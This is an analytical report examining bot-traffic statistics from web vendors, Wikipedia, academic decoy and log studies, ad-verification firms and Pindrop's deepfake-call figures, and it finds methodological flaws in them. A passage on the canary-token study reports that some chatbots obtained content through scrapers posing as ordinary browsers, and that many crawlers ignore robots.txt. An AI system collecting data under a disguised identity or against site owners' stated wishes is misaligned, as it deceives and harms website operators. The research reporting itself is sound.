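**Differences in clients** can be very large. Fastly's January report compares industries with its overall average, and multiplying out the differences gives each industry's share. Advertising technology companies had 31% less human traffic than average, so bots made about 65% of their requests. Travel companies had 46% more human traffic, which puts their bots at about 26%. One firm measured both in the same month, so a change in the mix of customers could easily produce the gap between Fastly's 49% and Imperva's 53%. (The low figure for travel is surprising, given how much scraping airlines attract. Either Fastly's travel customers are unusual or some of the scrapers there pass as people.)

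Vendors' client bases also vary greatly in size and type. In September 2026 TechnologyChecker found Cloudflare's bot-management product on about 2.06 million live domains, Akamai's on 25,984 and DataDome's on 8,801. DataDome is another firm that specializes in stopping bots, and the few thousand companies that chose a specialist are unlikely to have typical traffic.

Bot share also varies by location. Bots made 76.6% of the requests that Cloudflare received from Singapore in June 2026, 49.4% of those from the United States and 11.8% of those from Mexico. The differences are mostly due to where the computers are, since bots tend to run in data centers and Singapore has many of them. A network with more Latin American visitors will therefore report a lower bot share. Fastly's bot share is also lower in that region, working out at about 36% for Latin America and 63% for Japan and the Asia-Pacific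 region.

Definitions affect how bots are classified more than how many are counted. Fastly classes 99% of bot requests as unwanted, but this includes "unverifiable automation, like API clients", which could be a business partner's software checking stock levels. Fastly's glossary says unwanted bots "provide no business value to websites", but Fastly can hardly judge that for software it can't identify. King and Griffeth (2026) go further in *Nearly Half the Web Isn’t Human*, writing that these bots "aren't harmless crawlers". The 99% is better read as the share of bot requests that Fastly could not match to its list.

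### Fastly's unexplained jump

Fastly's reported bot share rose from 29% to 49%, and nothing it has disclosed about its clients or definitions explains the increase. If human traffic stayed level, the number of bot requests would have had to grow about 2.4 times in a few months. Cloudflare's network is far larger and would have shown a web-wide surge of that size, but its bot share barely changed over the same period, from 30.1% in the third quarter to 29.6% in January.

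Fastly, a content delivery network, keeps copies of popular pages close to visitors (the cache) and passes other requests on to the customer's own server (the origin). Its January report does look at traffic in a new way, by separating these two kinds of request. Bots made 47% of requests for cached content and 60% of requests that went to the origin. For the total to be 49%, about 85% of requests must have been for cached content. A different mix in the earlier report could not by itself explain the rise from 29%, because any mix of these two shares gives a total between 47% and 60%.

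Wanted bots also fell from 3.6% of traffic to between 0.5% and 0.7%, if Fastly's rounded figures are consistent. Search engines and monitoring services didn't cut their crawling by four-fifths that winter, so Fastly probably measured a different body of traffic, tightened its list of wanted bots or changed its detector. Any of these would make the two reports impossible to compare. King and Griffeth write that the 49% "alone isn't surprising", but they don't mention the figure their company had published for the third quarter of 2025, which was 20 points lower.

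### Large growth from a small base

HUMAN Security's figure for AI agents has the same problem as Thales's 12.5-fold rise in AI-driven attacks. Traffic from agents and AI-driven browsers grew by thousands of percent in 2025 but remained a tiny percentage of the total. If agents made one request in every 100,000 at the start of the year, growth of 5,000% would bring them to 51 in every 100,000, or about 0.05%, with other traffic unchanged. The growth rate still matters, because another year of it would take them to 2.6%.

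Akamai reports that AI bot traffic on its network quadrupled in a year, a 300% rise, but was still nearly 1% of bot traffic. Even if bots made up half of all traffic on the network, AI bots would account for less than 0.5% of the total. Akamai counts only the bots it can identify as AI, so the true level could be higher.

In June 2026 Fastly reported that AI traffic on its network rose 30% between January and May, about 6.5 times as fast as human traffic (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI traffic on Fastly network jumps 30% in five months*). That implies human traffic rose by just under 5%. Fastly's January report had put AI at 8% of wanted bot requests, or roughly 0.05% of all requests. If the June research used the same definition, the 30% rise brought AI to about 0.06% of the total. The June research also covers agents and API-based systems, so its starting share was probably higher, but readers can't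 tell what the 30% amounts to unless Fastly publishes that share.

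## Bots counted by Wikipedia and by university researchers

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and its sister sites, counts bots only on its own sites, so it has no client list to skew the sample. It has a small commercial interest, because its subsidiary Wikimedia Enterprise sells bulk access to companies that might otherwise scrape the sites. But it publishes its page view counts, and outsiders can add their own checks. For an analysis of Wikipedia's readership, Pew Research Center (2026) excluded the views that the Foundation labels as bots. It also dropped any page that got less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, because such a lopsided mix suggests bots.

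### Why one site has several bot shares

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, put bots at about 35% of the Foundation's page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic. The two shares can differ because the Foundation, like Fastly, keeps copies of popular pages close to visitors. Serving a copy costs little, but a request for a page that nobody nearby has opened recently has to travel to a core data center, which costs much more. People tend to read the same pages, while crawlers work through the whole collection, including pages hardly anyone reads.

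If both figures are right, a bot's request was about 3.4 times as likely as a person's to reach the core. This estimate is rough because the 65% may include requests that don't count as page views. The engineers found the 65% by checking which visitors to the core ran JavaScript, the code that browsers execute when they load a page. A bot that operates a real browser would be counted as a person, so the true share of bots may be higher.

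The Foundation has to pay for this traffic. The bandwidth it uses for images, video and other files has grown by 50% since January 2024, which Mueller and colleagues attribute largely to scrapers. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, enough people watched a video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan to fill some of the Foundation's connections for about an hour. The engineers think the network would have coped if bots hadn't already been using so much of it.

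The bot share varied even more by measure at the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. *Access Patterns for Robots and Humans in Web Archives* (AlNoamany, Weigle and Nelson, 2013) found that robots accounted for 91% of sessions, 56% of requests and 80% of the data transferred. The average human session contained about eight times as many requests as the average robot session.

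### How a rise in readers became a fall

In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation's statistics showed 9% more human page views than a year earlier. Views from Brazil had jumped from 275 million to 1.5 billion, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), a thread on the Foundation's public bug tracker. Most of the Brazilian traffic did not come through a link from another page, and many of the visitors had no cookies. Bots had also inflated the count from Singapore earlier, but 99% of that traffic came from cloud data centers, where few people browse, while 99% of the Brazilian traffic came from outside them.

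The bots had exploited a gap in the Foundation's filter. It labelled any visitor with fewer than ten page views as human before checking how fast the visitor loaded pages, so a bot that kept changing its identity could pass as human at any speed.

Analysts found a better clue in the pages the bots were opening. Every Wikipedia article has a history, with pages that compare one version of the article with another. Few readers open these, but a crawler that follows every link opens all of them. The new rule looks for groups of internet addresses that request comparison pages for the same article within a short time. In a trial it removed 3% to 4% of the supposedly human traffic on an ordinary day in April and about 85% on 25 May. (The 85% must refer to Brazil or some other badly affected part of the traffic, since the worldwide count for the month was up only 9%.)

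The Foundation recounted the months from March to August, according to heise online's report *Wikipedia*. In October it announced that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, as Pew Research Center notes. Readership had appeared to be growing before the Foundation changed its filter.

An invented example shows how a filter can do this. Suppose people load 1,000 pages in each of two years, while bots load 500 in the first year and 1,000 in the second. The old filter misses 20% of bot views, the new one misses 5%, and neither counts human views as bot views.

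| Filter | Views counted as human, year 1 | Views counted as human, year 2 | Apparent change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old filter in both years | 1,100 | 1,200 | +9% |
| Old filter, then new filter | 1,100 | 1,050 | −5% |
| New filter in both years | 1,025 | 1,050 | +2% |

Human readership doesn't change in this example. The old filter shows a rise because more bots get past it. Switching filters between the two years turns the rise into a fall. Even using the better filter for both years shows slight growth, because it still misses some bots.

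The Foundation's 8% fall has the problem in the middle row. The Foundation normally keeps raw request logs for only 90 days, so it couldn't apply the new rule to 2024. If the rule would have removed 3% to 4% of views counted as human worldwide that year, as it did in the April trial, a like-for-like comparison would show a fall of about 4% to 5%. This adjustment is the same whether the rule correctly removed bots or mistook readers for bots.

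Some of the decline is probably real. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, a 2026 log study, cites research by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan on Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. Google introduced the summaries in stages, so the researchers could compare language editions of Wikipedia. They estimated that the summaries reduced search traffic to the English edition. A filter change that affected all editions equally would cancel out in that comparison.

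The Foundation had been more careful with an earlier change. Before 2020 it removed only the bots that identified themselves. Its staff put the official bot share at about 20% of requests and suspected the true share was perhaps 5 to 8 points higher, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. When a stricter filter went live in 2020, an analyst recommended in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Update regular reporting to reflect break-out of "automated" traffic* that the main reports keep the old definition, and give no year-on-year change for the stricter count, until a full year of data existed under the new definition.

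The count that the Foundation corrected in 2025 soon went wrong again. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Inflated user traffic since November 2025* (2025) reports that views counted as human from Vietnam were up about 260% by November 2025, and that most of the traffic in a sample came from an internet provider that scrapers are known to use to pass as households. The inflation continued into January 2026. A volunteer from a smaller Wikipedia complained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025* that the public statistics were no longer reliable. Pew's count of 88 billion non-human views of Wikipedia in 2025 is therefore probably too low. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, excluded known bots from its analysis but still expected the real audience to be smaller than its charts showed.

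### What decoy sites can measure

University researchers often study bots with decoy websites, or honeysites, which people have no reason to visit. Almost every visitor must be a bot, so the researchers don't have to rely on a detector to tell bots from people. But a site without human readers can't show what share of ordinary traffic comes from bots.

Li, Amin Azad and colleagues ran 100 decoy sites for seven months for their 2021 paper *Good Bot, Bad Bot*. The sites received 26.4 million requests from more than 287,000 internet addresses, about a quarter of which belonged to clearly malicious bots. Each site averaged over 1,200 requests a day, though it had no content that people wanted to read. At that rate, bots would make about 92% of requests on a site where people make 100 requests a day, but only about 1% on a site where people make 100,000. The 1% figure is too low, because busy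 sites attract more bots than decoys do. Still, the calculation helps to explain why Incapsula found such high bot shares on tiny sites.

Decoys are little help in testing Prince's claim about AI agents, because agents visit the sites their users' tasks require, and few tasks would involve a decoy. They are better suited to comparing bot defenses. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, a 2026 decoy study, ran experiments from January to May of that year on sites with no defenses, one defense or several. The sites combined static content, meant for indexing bots and simple scrapers that don't run JavaScript, with dynamic elements to capture a wide range of bot behavior.

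Decoys can also show which bots hide their identity. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026), Seiden, Kim and colleagues built 20 websites about invented people and companies and showed each visitor different details, such as a person's hometown. After leaving the sites open for two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the people and companies. If a chatbot gave a hometown that only one visitor had seen, that visitor's copy of the page had reached the chatbot. The researchers traced the sources of 18 of the chatbots this way.

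Six of the 18 chatbots returned content that had gone to visitors with ordinary browser names such as Chrome, so anyone who counts AI crawlers by their declared names will miss some. Ten returned content collected by the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, so a visit that a network classes as search may also supply a chatbot. Most of the chatbots kept returning the content after the researchers took the sites offline, so one visit can supply many answers. The study covered only 20 sites, and the researchers queried the chatbots from a single American campus, so they may have missed some scrapers.

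### What server logs can measure

A website's logs record people as well as bots, so they can show the share of its traffic that comes from bots, but only for that site. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) collected 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days and grouped them into about 762,000 visits. Bots that gave a recognizable name made 42% of the visits.

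That figure isn't the sites' true bot share. To protect privacy, the university had removed logged-in users and people on its own Wi-Fi, which raises the measured share. The researchers removed the university's security scanners, and the university probably blocked some disguised bots before they reached the logs, both of which lower it. The other 58% includes bots with ordinary browser names.

Two crawlers, one from the Chinese search engine Yisou and one from Apple, made nearly a third of all the visits. Without them, the share of declared bots falls from 42% to 15%, so one company's decision to crawl a site can greatly change the site's bot share.

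The logs were better evidence of how bots behave. To test whether bots obey robots.txt, a file of a site's requests to bots, Kim and colleagues changed the file on one busy site every two weeks. Average compliance was 62% with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages and 26% with a request that most bots stay away entirely.

Bot shares at other sites can be far higher. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots and crawlers accounted for 80% to 95% of the traffic to one website, that of a community water-testing organization in Ithaca, New York, over 20 days. The range is so wide because the estimate relies on patterns in the site's logs that look automated.

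### What an estimate for the whole web would need

A sound estimate would need a random sample of websites, complete logs from all of them and a detector with known error rates. The sample wouldn't have to be large. If the standard deviation of bot shares across sites were 25 percentage points, logs from 400 randomly chosen sites would give the average site's share to within about 2.5 points.

But the average site's share is very different from the bot share of all web traffic, because a few companies such as Google and Meta receive so much of that traffic. A random sample of 400 sites would almost certainly miss them. Researchers would need those companies' logs, and the companies have little reason to release them.

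Many small sites can't supply good data. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025) found that the analytics software used for the online collections of museums, libraries and archives isn't designed to count bots, and that most collections didn't notice the bots until they caused trouble. Where complete logs exist, they contain personal data. Removing the records of human visitors, as Kim's university partly did, protects their privacy but makes it impossible to calculate bots' share of traffic.

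Measuring the detector's errors is also hard. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study of bots that evade detection, researchers bought traffic from bot services and gave each service its own web address, so they knew every visitor to that address was a bot. This method measures the detector's miss rate for the kind of bots people can buy. Measuring its false positive rate would require visitors known to be human who use the same mix of phones, browsers and networks as the public.

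Some of the tools for such a survey already exist. Van Boxem, Barbette and colleagues (2026) detect bots from ordinary server logs, using each visitor's declared name and its requests for the favicon, the small icon that browsers show on a tab. Researchers could apply this method to many sites without installing anything on them. The paper opens with the claim that bots make roughly half of all web requests, but that figure can't have come from the 4.6 million requests on which they tested the method.

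## Bot checks sold to advertisers

Advertisers usually pay for website ads by the impression, meaning each time the ad appears on a page. A bot that loads the page also triggers an impression, and the advertiser pays for it. Ad-verification firms sell advertisers a count of these impressions and a way to avoid them. The best known are DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security, which also publishes the traffic benchmark covered earlier. DoubleVerify charges by volume. *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's revenue was $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026.

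### What the industry counts as invalid

The advertising industry calls impressions that shouldn't count "invalid traffic". The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) sets the rules for detecting and filtering it. The council is a US nonprofit whose members include media companies, advertisers and agencies. It accredits measurement firms that pass a yearly audit by independent accountants.

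The rules divide invalid traffic into two categories. General invalid traffic is what a firm can catch with lists and simple checks, including crawlers that identify themselves and requests from data centers known for bots. Sophisticated invalid traffic takes more analysis to detect and includes bots that pose as people. Neither category requires bad intent. Imperva calls Google's search crawler a "good" bot and Fastly calls it "wanted", but an ad shown to it still counts as invalid traffic. Invalid-traffic rates therefore can't be compared with the "bad bot" shares that security firms publish.

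Accredited firms must filter out general invalid traffic. Detecting sophisticated invalid traffic is optional, and the Media Rating Council acknowledges in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) that a material amount of it very likely goes undetected. An accredited firm's count of invalid traffic is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Before and after the auction

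Many online ads are sold in an auction that runs while the page loads. The website offers the space through an exchange, buying platforms bid for it on behalf of advertisers, and the winner's ad appears. A verification firm can check for bots at two points.

The first check, called "pre-bid", happens before the purchase. The firm keeps lists of internet addresses, browser names and device identifiers that it has seen bots use, and the exchange or buying platform can check a visitor against these lists before bidding. The firm usually can't stop the sale. According to the Media Rating Council, the platform decides whether to check, which details to compare and what to do with the result. The auction's technical standard recommends passing on the visitor's address and browser name but doesn't require it, so the platform may not have the detail that would identify the bot.

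The second check happens after the ad appears. Code in the ad sends data to the firm, which classifies the impression. DoubleVerify then removes general invalid traffic from the count of billable impressions and tells clients about malicious traffic so they can seek refunds from publishers, according to the blog post *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor* (2026).

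Accreditation requires only the second check. The council discourages careless use of the first, because bot operators can learn from failed requests which disguises don't work.

### Ads shown to bots that say so

On 28 March 2025 Adalytics, a company that analyzes ad campaigns for advertisers, published evidence that bots were getting past these checks. Like the decoy studies, its report *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* starts with visitors known to be bots. It uses records from three crawlers that save whatever a page loads, including the ads.

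- HTTP Archive studies how websites are built. Its crawler runs from Google's data centers and announces itself with the string "PTST", which has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013.
- URLScan opens suspicious links for security researchers. By default it presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.
- An unnamed company supplied the third set of records. Its crawler also poses as an ordinary browser.

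Adalytics then found notes from the buying platform in the code of some ads, such as "charge-allDoubleVerifyBotAvoidance", which it took as a sign that the advertiser was paying for bot filtering. On 16 June 2023, msn.com showed URLScan's crawler a US Navy recruiting ad with that note in its code.

The report's error rates are for a tool that IAS sells to publishers to label each visitor valid or invalid. In records from 2022 to 2024, the tool labelled HTTP Archive's crawler as human 16% of the time (the report's summary gives 17%). In records from 2019 to 2024 covering more than 1,200 websites, it labelled URLScan's crawler as human 77% of the time.

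The 16% is an average of very uneven results. HTTP Archive visited washingtonpost.com in each of the 32 months from January 2022 to August 2024, and the tool labelled its crawler human in 22 of them. During one page view, a Swiss news site queried the tool 57 times about URLScan's crawler and got 40 answers of "bot" and 17 of "human". Some of the errors may therefore come from how particular sites call the tool, or from what information they send it about the visitor.

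Misses on this scale could make a bot count far too low. The Arena Group, a publisher that blocks declared bots, told Adalytics that bots make 25% to 30% of its page visits. If bots made 30% of a site's visits, a tool that missed 16% of bot visits and never mistook a person for a bot would report a bot share of 25%. A tool that missed 77% would report 7%.

Bots were sometimes shown ads even after being detected. In February 2023, IAS's tool correctly flagged URLScan's crawler on a quilting blog, but the page still showed the crawler an ad for the Grand Ole Opry. A note in the ad's code referred to IAS's filter for suspicious activity.

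Adalytics states that it doesn't estimate how many ads bots received or what those ads cost. Its evidence against DoubleVerify and HUMAN consists of examples of ads, so it doesn't show how often their checks fail.

An older experiment measured a failure rate with a method much like the one in *FP-Inconsistent*. The fraud researcher Shailin Dhar set up a website, bought bot traffic for it and installed several firms' detectors. IAS's filter caught 17% of the bots, according to his 2017 write-up, which Adalytics quotes. The test covered one site and one batch of traffic, which was chosen to be hard to catch. HTTP Archive's crawler, by contrast, is among the easiest bots to catch. PPC Land reported that Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed Adalytics' findings, compared missing such a bot to missing a sock puppet holding up a sign that identifies it.

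### What the firms replied

DoubleVerify (2025) published a long rebuttal ten days later. It had checked the report's 115 examples against its own records:

| Result of DoubleVerify's check | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| No sign that DoubleVerify was measuring the ad | 62 |
| Matched to its records, and invalidated after the ad appeared | 43 |
| Too old, so it no longer had the data | 10 |

More than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, which doesn't declare itself, so DoubleVerify has a fair complaint about a report presented as an analysis of declared bots. DoubleVerify also says that in at least one case the "BotAvoidance" note appeared although the advertiser had never switched on the filter, which weakens the inference that advertisers were billed for the filter whenever the note appeared in the code.

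In its rebuttal, DoubleVerify accuses Adalytics of failing to distinguish general from sophisticated invalid traffic, but its own classification of the URLScan crawler is inconsistent. It says it often identifies the crawler as sophisticated, yet it had classified nearly 80% of the matched impressions as general. The label matters to clients because one kind is removed from the count, while the other may require a refund claim.

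DoubleVerify's success rates are also hard to reconcile. It says its pre-bid filter cuts general invalid traffic by 75% to 98%, depending on the client's settings, and elsewhere claims a success rate of over 99% on one large platform. Readers can't tell whether the 99% is the share of bots stopped or the share of all impressions that were clean. A 99% share of clean impressions would be weak evidence that the filter works, since DoubleVerify says declared bots and known data centers make up well under 1% of impressions even without it.

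DoubleVerify estimates that less than 0.3% of the impressions it evaluates are general invalid traffic it can't filter before the sale because of technical limits. It evaluates over 2 billion impressions a day, so that could be up to 6 million ads a day. Adalytics could find thousands of affected brands among that many ads. At an assumed $5 per thousand, 6 million ads would cost advertisers about $30,000 a day if nobody took them off the bill.

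The dispute is mainly about whether anyone removes ads shown to bots from the bill, and neither side has published evidence that outsiders can check. Adalytics cites invoices and log files that clients showed it privately, while DoubleVerify cites its own records. The Media Rating Council objected that Adalytics had ignored the required check after the ad appears. The council audits whether firms apply the bot lists, but it has no insight into billing. It hadn't tested the individual examples, and it encouraged the firms to share what their records showed.

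The council's reply also describes limits on what accreditation had covered. HUMAN only advises exchanges and buying platforms, which decide whether to bid. IAS had no accreditation for its pre-bid service or for the publisher tool with the 16% error rate. The Media Rating Council (2026) accredited the pre-bid service in June 2026.

### The lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for defamation and false advertising, among other claims. It argued that the Adalytics report implied that DoubleVerify's customers routinely pay for ads shown to bots. Adalytics answered that it had examined only the checks made before the auction and had never claimed that DoubleVerify's customers paid for particular bot impressions. This defense is awkward because the report's first paragraph describes invoices suggesting that advertisers had paid for ads shown to declared bots.

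On 27 April 2026, Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal court in Maryland allowed most of DoubleVerify's claims against Adalytics to proceed, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. He dismissed the claim of interference with business relations but allowed DoubleVerify to refile it. He did not rule on the reliability of the bot checks, because a judge at this stage must accept the plaintiff's allegations as true. To win on false advertising, DoubleVerify must show that Adalytics published the report to promote its own products.

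Chuang also doubted part of DoubleVerify's argument. The company had suggested that some of the ads came from customers who don't use its pre-bid filter, but it didn't allege that any material number of customers buy ads that way. DoubleVerify's rebuttal has the same gap. It attributes all 27 examples from 2024 to test campaigns, switched-off filters and similar conditions, without saying whether a material number of customers buy ads under those conditions.

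DoubleVerify and Adalytics both sell services that the dispute affects. Before Adalytics' report came out, DoubleVerify wrote that studies by "self-interested commercial entities" were best viewed as marketing, but that description also fits its own rebuttal. Rijo's *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost* (2026) reports that BidSwitch, a network connecting more than 200 ad platforms, now offers Adalytics' audits. afaqs!'s *Nielsen completes acquisition of ad verification firm DoubleVerify* (2026) reports that DoubleVerify became a private company when the audience-measurement firm Nielsen completed its purchase. Investors will probably see less of DoubleVerify's data as a result.

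### Losses of $6 billion or $84 billion

Estimates of what fake traffic costs advertisers differ far more than estimates of bot traffic. The low estimates come from the Association of National Advertisers, a US trade body, and White Ops, which later became HUMAN. In four studies between 2014 and 2019, White Ops measured the campaigns of several dozen of the association's members for about two months and scaled up the result. Most of the high estimates come from Juniper Research, a British market-research firm, and one comes from the World Federation of Advertisers.

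| Estimate | Year of the loss | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White Ops, 2014 study | 2015 | $6.3 billion |
| White Ops, 2015 study | 2016 | $7.2 billion |
| White Ops, 2017 study | 2017 | $6.5 billion |
| White Ops, 2019 study | 2019 | $5.8 billion |
| Juniper, 2017 forecast | 2018 | $19 billion |
| Juniper, 2019 forecast | 2023 | $100 billion |
| Juniper, 2023 estimate | 2023 | $84 billion |
| World Federation of Advertisers | 2025 | over $50 billion |

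In 2022, Adalytics notes, the association cited Juniper's $100 billion figure and a loss of $51 million a day. Even the daily figure, which comes to about $19 billion a year, is more than three times what the association's last study with White Ops had found.

Some of the gap comes from scope, because White Ops counted bots while Juniper also counts schemes such as fake app installs. Most of it comes from the share of ad spending that each assumes is lost. Juniper's $19 billion was 9% of the world's digital ad spending. Its $84 billion for 2023 was 22%, which implies total spending of about $380 billion that year. At 9%, the 2023 loss would have been about $34 billion. White Ops' $5.8 billion would be 1.5% of the $380 billion.

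The 2019 White Ops study put *attempted* fraud at 20% to 35% of all ad impressions, but found that much less got through and was paid for. Juniper presents its 22% as money lost, but the figure falls within the White Ops range for attempts, which may help explain how the share can get so high.

Extreme results also overshadow averages because they are much more quotable. In one of the association's studies, which covered ten billion ads from 49 advertisers, one company had shown 37% of a campaign to bots, but that figure describes only that company.

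The same firm can overstate bot traffic in public and understate it to a client. In a hypothetical campaign, the firm's pre-bid lists block 4 million bot requests, and the advertiser then buys 10 million impressions at $5 per thousand. Bots account for 1 million of those impressions, but the firm's check after the sale catches only 400,000, and the advertiser pays for the remaining 9.6 million impressions.

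| Where the figure appears | Calculation | Bot share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's press release | 4.4 million detected out of 14 million requests | 31% |
| The client's statement | 400,000 removed out of 10 million impressions | 4% |
| The impressions the client pays for | 600,000 missed out of 9.6 million | 6% |

Both of the firm's figures are arithmetically correct, but the statement implies that the client pays nothing for ads that no person saw, when it pays $3,000. The press release describes a much bigger problem, most of which costs the client nothing.

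Companies that sell ad space have a reason to publish low figures. In 2019, White Ops put attempted fraud at 20% to 35%. That same year, the ad platform Kargo advertised that invalid traffic on its marketplace was under 0.3% after it installed White Ops' filter. Adalytics later found Kargo and other platforms showing ads to bots.

### CHEQ's 76% for visits from X

CHEQ, which sells protection against fake clicks and visits, told the news site Mashable in February 2024 that about 76% of visits from X to its clients' websites over Super Bowl weekend were fake. The comparable figures for TikTok and Facebook were between 2% and 3%. Other outlets soon repeated the claim.

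The sample was 144,000 visits over three days from about 15,000 clients, so the average client received about ten. Mashable warned that the sample wasn't scientific. The TikTok figure was based on more than 40 million visits.

A sample this small is easy to distort. At 76%, about 109,000 visits were fake and 35,000 were real. CHEQ had put the fake share for X at about 32% in January, and at that rate the same number of real visits would have come with about 16,000 fake ones. About 93,000 extra bot visits would therefore account for the jump to 76%, and one person with a simple script could send that many to a handful of sites in an hour. A bot can also report any page as the one it came from, so unless CHEQ ruled this out, some of the visits may never have involved X.

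CHEQ's comparison with other platforms suggests that something unusual was happening to its clients' traffic from X, and the high January figure makes a one-weekend fluke less likely. But the 76% is a share of visits to the websites of companies that bought protection against fake visits, so it can't show how many of X's users are bots or how many of those who saw an ad there were real people.

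## Pindrop's figures on fraud by synthetic voice

Call centers, like advertisers, need to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. The best-known figures on fraud by synthetic voice come from Pindrop, which sells software that checks callers' identities and looks for signs of fraud. Vijay Balasubramaniyan co-founded the Atlanta company in 2011. It counts seven of the ten largest US banks among its customers, along with insurers, healthcare providers and large retailers.

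Pindrop's detector, Pulse, analyzes a call's audio for signs that no live person is speaking. It flags a call as "non-live" if it detects a synthetic voice, which software generates, or a replay, which is a recording played over the phone. Pindrop often calls both deepfakes. It doesn't count clones of a particular person's voice separately in any of its headline figures.

The most quoted figure comes from Pindrop's *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025), which reports that deepfake attacks rose by more than 1,300% in one year. According to a footnote, the figure is based on Pindrop's analysis of more than 1.2 billion calls from 2023 and 2024.

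### One a month or one every two days

In the press release for its report, Pindrop (2025) announced that deepfake fraud attempts had jumped 1,300%, "from an average of one per month to seven per day". That would be an increase of about 21,200%. The report itself gives the starting point as one every two days, which makes the increase exactly 1,300%. So the percentage fits the report, and the press release has the wrong starting point. Speech Technology's *Voice Deepfake Fraud Surged 1300 Percent* repeated the percentage and the wrong starting point in the same sentence.

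The error probably came from Balasubramaniyan's interviews. In Georgia Tech's *When a Video Isn't Real*, he recalls about one deepfake a month at the beginning of 2023, when the numbers were lowest. Biometric Update's *Pindrop raises $100M in venture debt to scale voice deepfake protection* (2024) quotes him as saying there was one attack a month throughout 2023, then one per customer per day in the first four months of 2024. The article calls this a 450% increase, but a rise from one a month to one a day is about 30-fold, or 2,900%.

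Pindrop has also published several growth rates for what sounds like the same thing. Balasubramaniyan said on a Biometric Update podcast that audio deepfakes rose 760% between 2023 and 2024. Pindrop's *The Year Trust Broke* (2026) reports an 880% rise in deepfake attacks in 2024, but the 2025 report it cites gives 1,300%.

### Seven a day across all clients

The report doesn't specify whether its figure of seven attacks a day is per client or for all clients together. On the podcast, Balasubramaniyan described one deepfake a day per customer and seven a day at some customers, but he told Georgia Tech it was seven a day per customer.

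The report's figures by sector suggest that seven attacks a day is a total for all clients. Pindrop gives daily attacks for large national banks, regional banks, other financial firms and insurers. Attacks on large national banks rose from 1.6 a day in the first quarter of 2024 to 5.5 in the fourth. The first three groups add up to 3.5 a day in the first quarter and 8.7 in the fourth, an increase of 149%. Pindrop reports the same increase for banks as a whole, and adding the figures would make no sense if they were averages per bank. Insurers add 0.1 a day in the first quarter and 0.5 in the fourth, so the combined total rose from 3.6 to 9.2 a day, which makes seven a plausible figure for the year.

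Seven a day for each client would also contradict the rest of the report. Pindrop's data on fraud rates cover 79 customers, which at that rate would have had about 202,000 deepfake attacks a year. Pindrop estimates that a fraud attempt of some kind occurs every 46 seconds, which is about 686,000 a year. Deepfakes would then be 29% of fraud, but Pindrop puts machine-generated voices at 0.9% of confirmed fraud. Balasubramaniyan may have been counting every synthetic voice his clients received, fraudulent or not.

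If the seven a day is a total, it comes to about 2,600 calls a year, or about two in a million if all 1.2 billion calls took place in 2024 and four in a million if half of them did. Pulse analyzed only 130 million calls in 2024, and if all the attacks were among those, the rate was about 20 in a million. The report's other figures give a similar rate of 15 in a million, since Pindrop found fraud in 1 of every 599 calls and machine-generated voices in 0.9% of fraud.

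### Growth without a level

If deepfake fraud rose 1,300% at three call centers that each take a million calls a year, it could go from 1 call to 14 at the first, from 100 to 1,400 at the second, and from 50,000 to 700,000 at the third. All three could report the same percentage increase, although deepfake fraud would still be rare at the first and would make up 70% of calls at the third.

Pindrop's clients were much closer to the first. The table uses the estimate of 15 in a million for 2024 and divides it by 14 to get the 2023 figure.

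| Per million calls | 2023 | 2024 | Growth | Calls added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraud of every kind | 1,323 | 1,669 | 26% | 346 |
| Fraud with a machine-generated voice | 1.1 | 15 | 1,300% | 14 |

Deepfake fraud grew 50 times as fast as fraud in general, but fraud in general added about 25 times as many calls.

### What the other percentages count

The report and its publicity contain at least five more large increases, and they measure different things.

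| Increase | What rose | Comparison | Level reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 680% | Share of calls with a synthetic or replayed voice | First quarter of 2024 with all of 2024 | 0.94% of calls |
| 475% | Synthetic voice attacks on insurers | Within 2024 | About one every two days |
| 173% | Share of calls with a synthetic voice | First quarter of 2024 with the fourth | 0.33% of calls |
| 149% | Synthetic voice attacks on banks | Within 2024 | 8.7 a day |
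| 107% | Fraud of every kind in calls to retailers | 2023 with 2024 | 1 in 127 calls |

Pindrop's publicity describes two of these figures differently from the report. In a web summary, Pindrop (2025) calls the 680% a year-over-year rise and says it is based on 1.2 billion calls. The report compares one quarter with a full year and uses 130 million calls. Pindrop writes that the first quarter resembled 2023, so the comparison with the previous year may not be far off. The headline section of the press release lists the 107% as a rise in synthetic voice attacks on retailers, but in the report it is the rise in all retail fraud, most of which may involve ordinary human voices.

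Replays account for most non-live calls. Non-live calls rose from 0.12% of all calls in the first quarter of 2024 to 2.11% in the fourth, when Pindrop puts synthetic voices at 0.33%. That leaves about 1.8% for replays, which would be roughly five-sixths of non-live calls. A replay can be a criminal playing a recording of a customer, but Pindrop acknowledges that a television or radio in the background can also trigger the detector.

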